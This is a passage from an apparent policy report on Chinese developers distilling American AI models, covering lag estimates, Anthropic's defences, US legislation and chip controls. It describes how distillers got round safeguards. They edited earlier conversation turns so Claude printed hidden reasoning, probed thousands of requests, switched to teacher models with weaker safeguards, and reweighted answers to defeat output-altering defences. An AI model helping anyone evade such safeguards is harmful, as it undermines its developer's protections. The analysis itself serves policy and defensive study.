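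The hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is even harder to explain by distillation. Anthropic warned in September that the model rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking, Ruberry reports. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude, but the public versions of those models refuse requests for that kind of hacking. Either Z.ai developed the skill through its own training, or it found a way around the refusals. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking, which roughly fits Anthropic's warning because Anthropic's first Mythos model was nearly six months old by then. If the skill came from Z.ai's own reinforcement learning, Chinese developers can catch up at about the usual speed even in a field where the American models they distil refuse requests.

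CNAS examined a similar pattern, in which Chinese models are closer to American ones in software engineering than in abstract puzzles, and decided that it couldn't be interpreted. Distillation would produce this pattern if software skills are easier to extract. The pattern would also appear if companies short of chips used them to develop skills that customers pay for.

Developers that distil little offer another comparison. ByteDance, which bans its staff from distilling rivals' models, has more chips than Moonshot but weaker language models. DeepSeek ran the smallest known distillation campaign against Claude, and CAISI put its V4 model about eight months behind the frontier, compared with six months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both cases fit the view that distillation gains a developer a few months, but the evidence is not strong, because ByteDance has had other problems and DeepSeek may have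 distilled GPT far more than Claude.

Statements by researchers in China also suggest that Chinese developers rely on distillation, but they don't show how much. CNAS cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

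The evidence fits a contribution of perhaps two to five months for companies that distil heavily, and less for DeepSeek. That is a real advantage when the whole lag is four to ten months. But it is too small to support the agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese AI development, since developers still have to supply the base models, the reinforcement learning and most of the training text themselves. This estimate is higher than Lambert's and Millidge's accounts suggest, mainly because the several-fold saving Epoch estimates, if roughly right, could not shorten the lag by much less.

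### If access ended

If American companies blocked all Chinese distillation tomorrow, Chinese developers would, by the formula, eventually fall another 3.3 months behind if they lost a twofold saving and 5.3 months if they lost a threefold one. Very little of this would be visible at first, because they would keep the text they had already collected and the models they had trained on it. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a skill, others can distil it freely from that developer's open-weight model. The effect would appear over the next generation or two of models, as frontier models gained new skills for which Chinese developers had no examples.

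Chinese developers cut off from American models would look for replacements, such as a domestic data industry, which Interconnected expects to appear once there is demand. They could also have their own models generate and filter examples, but that uses compute, so it would worsen the chip shortage for the developers that have used American models to ease it. A cut-off would therefore probably hurt most if the chip rules were tightened at the same time, and would hurt less if chip sales resumed.

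US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, National Herald reports. If he is right, a complete cut-off has a drawback for the United States, since it would push Chinese developers to stop following American ones. For this reason, an Interconnected article recounts, its writer once suggested to Lambert that letting some distillation happen might be a good way to keep a competitor behind. That is an odd policy to rely on, since the same article concedes that hard-working students do end up ahead of their teachers.

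American developers can also withhold their best models, which leaves Chinese developers to distill older ones. Anthropic held back the general release of the model underlying Fable 5 for an estimated 114 days, and during that time a Chinese developer could learn only from older Claude models. The Alibaba campaign took place entirely within that period. Anthropic told the senators that distillation helps China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, the restricted version of the withheld model, but Alibaba's operators must have been collecting text mostly or wholly from weaker models.

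Interconnects predicted that no open-weight model would match Mythos in 2026 because Chinese laboratories lack the resources to scale up their training, a reason unrelated to their access to the teacher model. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 suggests that the prediction may have proved wrong about hacking within six months, although the public release of Fable 5 in June makes this a poor test of it. Holding a model back for a few months seems to delay followers by a few months at most, and the American company loses revenue throughout. Interconnected likewise doubts that delayed or restricted releases would change much.

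### Data that could settle the share

The direct way to measure the effect of distillation would be to train the same Chinese model with and without distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that two frontier training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It suggests smaller controlled experiments, more study of what Chinese engineers say to one another, and an investigation of the resellers, whose traffic would show how much distillation the American companies miss.

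Smaller experiments would be the most informative of these if they reproduced how developers actually train models. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a large open base model on a closed model's text, give that copy and an unmodified copy the same reinforcement learning, and measure how much extra compute the unmodified copy needs to reach the same scores on private tests. Most published experiments use student models with a few billion parameters, or stop before reinforcement learning.

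American companies already hold some of the missing evidence. Anthropic could publish the number of new tokens in each campaign by date and skill, excluding ordinary programming traffic. Researchers could then check whether a company's next model improved more in the skills it had collected data on than in others. They could start with MiniMax's overnight switch to a new Claude model, because the date is known and the model MiniMax was training came out soon afterwards. Researchers could also study the developers whose accounts Anthropic and OpenAI closed. If distillation is worth five months, those developers should have improved noticeably more slowly over the next six months than developers that never had access.

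## What companies and governments have done about distillation

American developers have tried to stop Chinese companies from training on their models' outputs, mostly with technical measures. The US government has written memos, threatened sanctions and drafted bills. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have punished any company for distillation.

### Terms of use, regional bans and detection

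OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission for this. These terms give the companies grounds to close accounts, and most honest users never notice them. They also deter businesses with assets or a reputation in the United States, but do little to deter developers that hide their identity.

Anthropic's ban on sales to China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It should completely cut off the companies most suspected of distillation, but it also blocks ordinary Chinese programmers. Resellers help both groups get around the ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use a model). Moonshot used one such network of 5,380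 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve. These checks make each false account more expensive to create, but honest customers have to spend time on them and give up some privacy. A customer who fails the check loses the account.

Detection works better across many accounts than on one at a time. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban those accounts together. It also blocks requests flagged by classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise extraction attempts.

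Anthropic says its safeguards have a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service that handles 10 million a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This makes trial and error expensive for distillers, one of which had tested over 12,000 different requests to find a few that worked, but honest customers blocked by mistake also pay.

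OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in the spring of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sharing could prevent a developer thwarted by one company's safeguards from turning to another company's model, as Z.ai reportedly did. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. By Anthropic's account, Z.ai's staff then switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. If this is right, distillation explains at least part of GLM-5.3's skill at hacking. But if companies share information, a customer wrongly flagged by one might then have trouble with all three.

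### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are the most useful text for training a student model, so all three companies show customers a summary instead of the full trace. This also prevents honest developers from inspecting the full reasoning when a model makes a mistake.

Anthropic sends customers' software the full trace of Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. The software returns the trace with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers found that they could sometimes get Claude to print the hidden text by changing the earlier part of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's system now checks that a trace comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they have changed.

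Anthropic first applied this check to accounts created from 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and then to every account using Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On several of its newest models, only the account that created a trace, or one linked to it, can use it again, so distillers can't easily move their traces to new accounts after a ban. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic also stops older models with weaker protections from reading newer models' traces.

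Many legitimate programs also edit conversations, by shortening long ones to save money, inserting reminders, or adding tools partway through. Their developers have had to rewrite the programs or let Anthropic's system discard the affected reasoning traces. Without those traces, the model loses its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens to do the same work. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

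### What researchers found when they tested the defences

Giving customers only final answers would protect a model best, at least on easy problems. In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, the student model learned very little from the answers to such problems without the reasoning steps. However, few customers would pay for a model that never gave explanations, and a student model can still learn from the code that a programming model gives as its answer.

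Summaries are a compromise and do not fully prevent distillation. Allouah and colleagues found that student models learned a fair amount from commercial models' summaries, even without special effort to select the useful ones.

A company can also alter its answers so that a student learns less from them. Allouah and colleagues analysed this as a game between the teacher's owner and the student's developer. Suppose each possible answer has a value v, which measures how much a student would learn from it. The owner wants to release fewer valuable answers without straying too far from the model's normal behaviour. Its best choice is

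released probability ∝ normal probability × e^(−λv),

where λ is the strength of the defence. The student's developer can respond by giving the valuable answers more weight in training:

training weight ∝ released probability × e^(ηv),

where η is the strength of the response. Suppose a model is equally likely to give two answers, one with a value of 1 and one with a value of 0. With λ = 1, the owner releases the valuable answer only 27 per cent of the time. With η = 1, the developer brings its weight back to 50 per cent, and the two formulas cancel. In practice the developer can only reweight answers it has collected, and has to estimate their value.

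Even so, students trained this way scored roughly 50 per cent higher than students that gave every answer equal weight, when both learned from models protected by the best existing defences. Earlier tests had used only the second kind of student, so they overstated how well the defences worked. The defences also slow the teacher down. On the school problems, the best existing one made the teacher take 2.9 times as long to answer, while a faster method from the same paper made it take 1.6 times as long.

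Javaheri and colleagues found a more serious problem in September 2026. They tested three strengths of a well-known method of altering the teacher's answers, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation, but the damage from the two milder versions almost disappeared once the student had gone through reinforcement learning. Only the strongest version had a lasting effect, and it made the teacher too poor for any company to sell.

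Summaries did no better. After reinforcement learning, student models taught with material derived from summaries improved about as much as those taught with the full reasoning. Testing after reinforcement learning is more realistic because Chinese developers already use it after fine-tuning.

These student models were small, and the tasks were in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A defence might last longer in law or writing, where answers are harder to check. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that companies may do better by looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, which is the aim of account tracing and information sharing. Altering answers also creates a risk that customers will rely on a deliberately worse answer without knowing it, whereas a customer whose request is wrongly blocked at least knows about it.

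### Evidence that the defences slowed anyone down

The countermeasures Anthropic announced in February 2026 did not stop the campaigns. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, compared with the 28.8 million it had reported in June. It also counted over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, compared with about 150,000 in its February report. Better detection may account for some of the increase. But DeepSeek can no longer be treated as a company that barely distilled Claude, which weakens any comparison based on that assumption.

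The measures introduced from late summer seem to have worked better. On 12 October Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than before. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign starting, and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own service, and says it doesn't know how long the defences will keep working.

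A reduction that large could still leave a lot of text. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 new tokens, a campaign of that size would yield 1.5 to 15 billion tokens after the reduction. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1 examples to train its Qwen student models to reason.

Reuters found some outside evidence in late November that better defences against distillation were slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot also slowed down, according to a summary of the same report in etnet's *智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026). It started distilling models from Google and Meta as training data from Anthropic's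 and OpenAI's models became harder to get.

These sources are anonymous, and a company behind schedule may prefer to blame American defences. But they are also admitting that the companies depended on American models, which is not in the companies' interest. Moonshot had told Chinese media that K3's improvement came from its architecture, not distillation, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

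Anthropic and OpenAI can achieve only so much alone, because distillers can switch to a different teacher model, as Moonshot did. As long as one company with a strong model has weaker defences, distillers can use that model and lose only the difference in capability between it and the best one. Google takes part in the information sharing, but Meta was not one of the three companies that started it.

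### What Washington has done

The US government first responded in April 2026, with the White House memo and the State Department's cable to diplomats. The administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models and singled out China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026).

In the same month, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The bill would have the government identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly extract capabilities from American models. The president could then consider sanctions under a 1977 emergency powers law, and the Commerce Department could consider adding them to the Entity List. The draft also encouraged a government-supported centre for sharing information about distillation.

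The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), a July report from the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA. The full House doesn't seem to have voted on it since. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the bill and put the Chinese companies on the Entity List (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Hansen argues that slowing China down would give American developers more time to make their models safe. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

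Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most direct threat on 23 July, a day after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. He wrote that if covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to The Straits Times. Commerce Department officials gave Chinese regulators a similar warning in Chengdu that month.

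In September the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three actions to American AI companies:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include very heavy use for the price of a subscription, and new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.
- Subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them.
- Share information across AI developers, cloud companies and the services that resell access to many models.

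The third could help most, since a developer may see little of the traffic that reaches its model through a cloud company. The second looks weak given the research on altered answers. The agencies themselves say that Chinese companies have quality checks designed to spot such countermeasures, and that they switch automatically to another route when one is blocked.

In October members of both parties proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write guidance on countering distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bill would also bring companies together to work on cyber defence. The guidance wouldn't punish anyone, and it would be most useful to smaller American developers that can't afford a large security team.

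When President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Reports of the meeting gave no sign of an agreement on distillation. In September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such talks could cover distillation, but neither government had said they would.

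The annual defence bill probably won't change much either. In early December, committee leaders agreed to add three technology bills to it, which deal with chips and chipmaking tools. Huizenga's bill was not among them, though the defence bill's final text had not been released.

The US government's restraint probably has more to do with trade than with doubts about the evidence. A committee of several US agencies approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but officials delayed the listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (The Straits Times, 2026). DeepSeek was one of more than 100 companies approved for the list but not yet added. As of mid-October, the government had not listed any developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The trade truce between the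 two countries runs until 10 January 2027 (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*), and the threat of listing may become more serious if the truce lapses.

A listing might also achieve less than its supporters expect. The Entity List restricts what American companies can send to a listed company, and the chip rules already restrict the most important items. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military. Z.ai has since released some of the strongest open-weight models. Financial sanctions could do more damage, because they can cut a company off from American customers, banks and investors.

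### Why existing law fits badly

Distillation isn't a crime in itself. American companies can try to use at least four kinds of law against it, but each covers only part of what they object to.

A developer that trains on Claude's answers without permission breaks Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic could sue for breach of contract. But the customer on record may be a reseller or a false identity. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors, and a buyer like that may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Even if Anthropic won in an American court, it would probably struggle to collect damages in China.

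Copyright gives AI companies even less protection. American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes by itself generally isn't covered. Copyright also protects only wording, while a student model mostly learns skills. Suing would be awkward for American AI companies too, since they argue that they may train on other people's copyrighted work.

Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers sold to millions of customers are not secret, and the law lets people study a product to work out how it was made. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify for protection because the owner encrypts them. Anthropic's new checks may therefore help it both prevent distillation and argue its case in court. It would still have to show that a company obtained the traces by improper means, such as deception.

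The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break this law just by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. A paying customer who trains on a model's answers is in a similar position. Using stolen API keys or payment cards makes a much stronger case for prosecution, but the crime is then the theft or fraud. A developer that opened an account in its own name and paid for its usage could collect the same text without committing either.

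The White House memo concluded that trade secret and computer fraud laws were inadequate against large-scale distillation, according to SUN MEDIA. The House bill is meant to fill this gap, but it relies heavily on whether a company has broken an AI developer's terms of service. Private companies write these terms and can change them at any time, so they would in effect decide which foreign companies risked federal sanctions.

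SUN MEDIA relays a proposal for a law that would cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. That would exclude most academic work and ordinary customers. It would also exclude a developer that buys conversations collected by someone else, unless the law covered buyers who knew where the text came from. Lawmakers would need to decide how much extraction counts as systematic, whether the developer must intend to build a competing model, and what happens when a third company trains on an open-weight model that was distilled from Claude. Without a limit, liability could pass through several generations of models to people who had never used Claude.

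Another difficulty is proving the accusations. The House bill would create a public list of offenders, and critics say the list could rest largely on what American AI companies report about their competitors. They want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. This would be an improvement, because Anthropic and the agencies have published little of their underlying evidence.

### China's response

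China's commerce ministry defends distillation as a standard technique and has promised to retaliate if the United States imposes sanctions. But the Chinese officials in Chengdu were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. That leaves room for a deal over stolen accounts and false identities, though Beijing has not committed to anything by it.

China also encourages distillation at home. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen promote other ways of reducing the need for computing power. A factory usually wants a small, cheap model for a narrow job, such as finding faults in parts, and that model can be distilled from a Chinese open-weight model. Beijing could therefore forbid covert distillation of American models without giving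 up this policy.

Chinese developers have asked for guidance on using foreign models. If the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued it, American officials would have something specific to negotiate over, and Chinese companies might take a domestic rule more seriously than Anthropic's terms of service. But the Chinese government has little reason to restrain its own developers while the United States is tightening its chip rules, unless it gets something in return.

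### Research, and Americans who use Chinese models

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects has warned that the term "distillation attacks" also covers ordinary research. Academics and small companies routinely train models on the outputs of larger ones, and many couldn't afford to do their work otherwise. A vague law could frighten them, or their universities' lawyers, into stopping. Allouah's and Javaheri's groups, for example, both trained student models on text from American commercial models in their research on defences. Javaheri and colleagues disclosed their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which approved publication, but researchers shouldn't need the approval of the companies whose products they test.

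Anthropic replies that it considers distillation itself legitimate and objects only to covert, industrial-scale campaigns, which usually involve fraud. That distinction is sensible, but it protects researchers only if it appears in the law. Critics of the House bill have asked Congress to add explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

Measures against Chinese developers could also hurt Americans who build on their models. Cursor and Thinking Machines Lab, for example, have used Moonshot's Kimi. An Entity List designation would not by itself stop an American company from downloading Kimi's weights, though it might make customers and investors nervous. Sanctions that banned dealings with Moonshot could prohibit that too, depending on whether officials counted a free download as a dealing, but copies already on American computers would be almost impossible to recall.

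The US government has so far avoided a general ban on Chinese models. Zhou describes a combination of technical defences, bans on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This approach could shrink the market for Chinese models while leaving them available to people with good reasons to use them.

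Anthropic warns that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards. In its own research, distillation from a frontier model improved a student model's abilities in biology and hacking even when the training text contained little about either. Anthropic also raises privacy concerns, saying that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests, including personal and company data, to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training.

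The privacy problem is a good reason for a government office or hospital to avoid those companies' online services, but it doesn't apply to someone who runs the downloaded weights on their own machine. The safety argument does cover downloaded models, but it applies to any capable model with weak safeguards, whoever made it. Rules based on what a model can do would address that risk better than rules based on how the developer got its training data.

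### Distillation defences compared with chip controls

The lag formula can be used to roughly compare stopping distillation with restricting chips. The estimates below assume that the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs to between a third and a half of what it would otherwise be. The chip estimates come from the three supply scenarios and use national totals.

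| Change | Likely addition to the lag |
|---|---|
| Defences remove half the benefit of distillation | 1.7 to 2.7 months |
| Defences remove all of it | 3.3 to 5.3 months |
| Chip controls hold instead of leaking | 2.3 months by the end of 2027, 2.6 by the end of 2028 |
| Chip controls hold instead of sales reopening | 4.7 months by the end of 2027, 6.7 by the end of 2028 |

The first row is the most realistic for distillation, because developers can switch teacher models, buy saved conversations and learn from summaries. On these estimates, good defences add about as much to the lag as stopping smuggling and large-scale renting of chips. But the effect of defences is limited to the benefit a developer was getting from distillation, while the effect of chip controls can keep growing as long as American companies add chips faster than Chinese ones.

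Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that defences against distillation would have an earlier effect than limits on rented compute, because they interfere with post-training, and so with updates to existing models. Limits on rented compute would matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Z.ai doesn't quite fit this pattern. It released an update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while its flagship, GLM-5.5, was late partly because of the distillation defences. The new chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond.

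Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, a twelve-month gap between releases would raise Moonshot's average lag by three months and its lag just before a release by six.

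Moonshot has responded by renting more compute in Europe, and it plans to talk to Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. But cloud companies can refuse to rent to Moonshot under the November rule, and Huawei's chips may not be ready for long training runs. Moonshot has already found another teacher model, which is easier than getting more compute.
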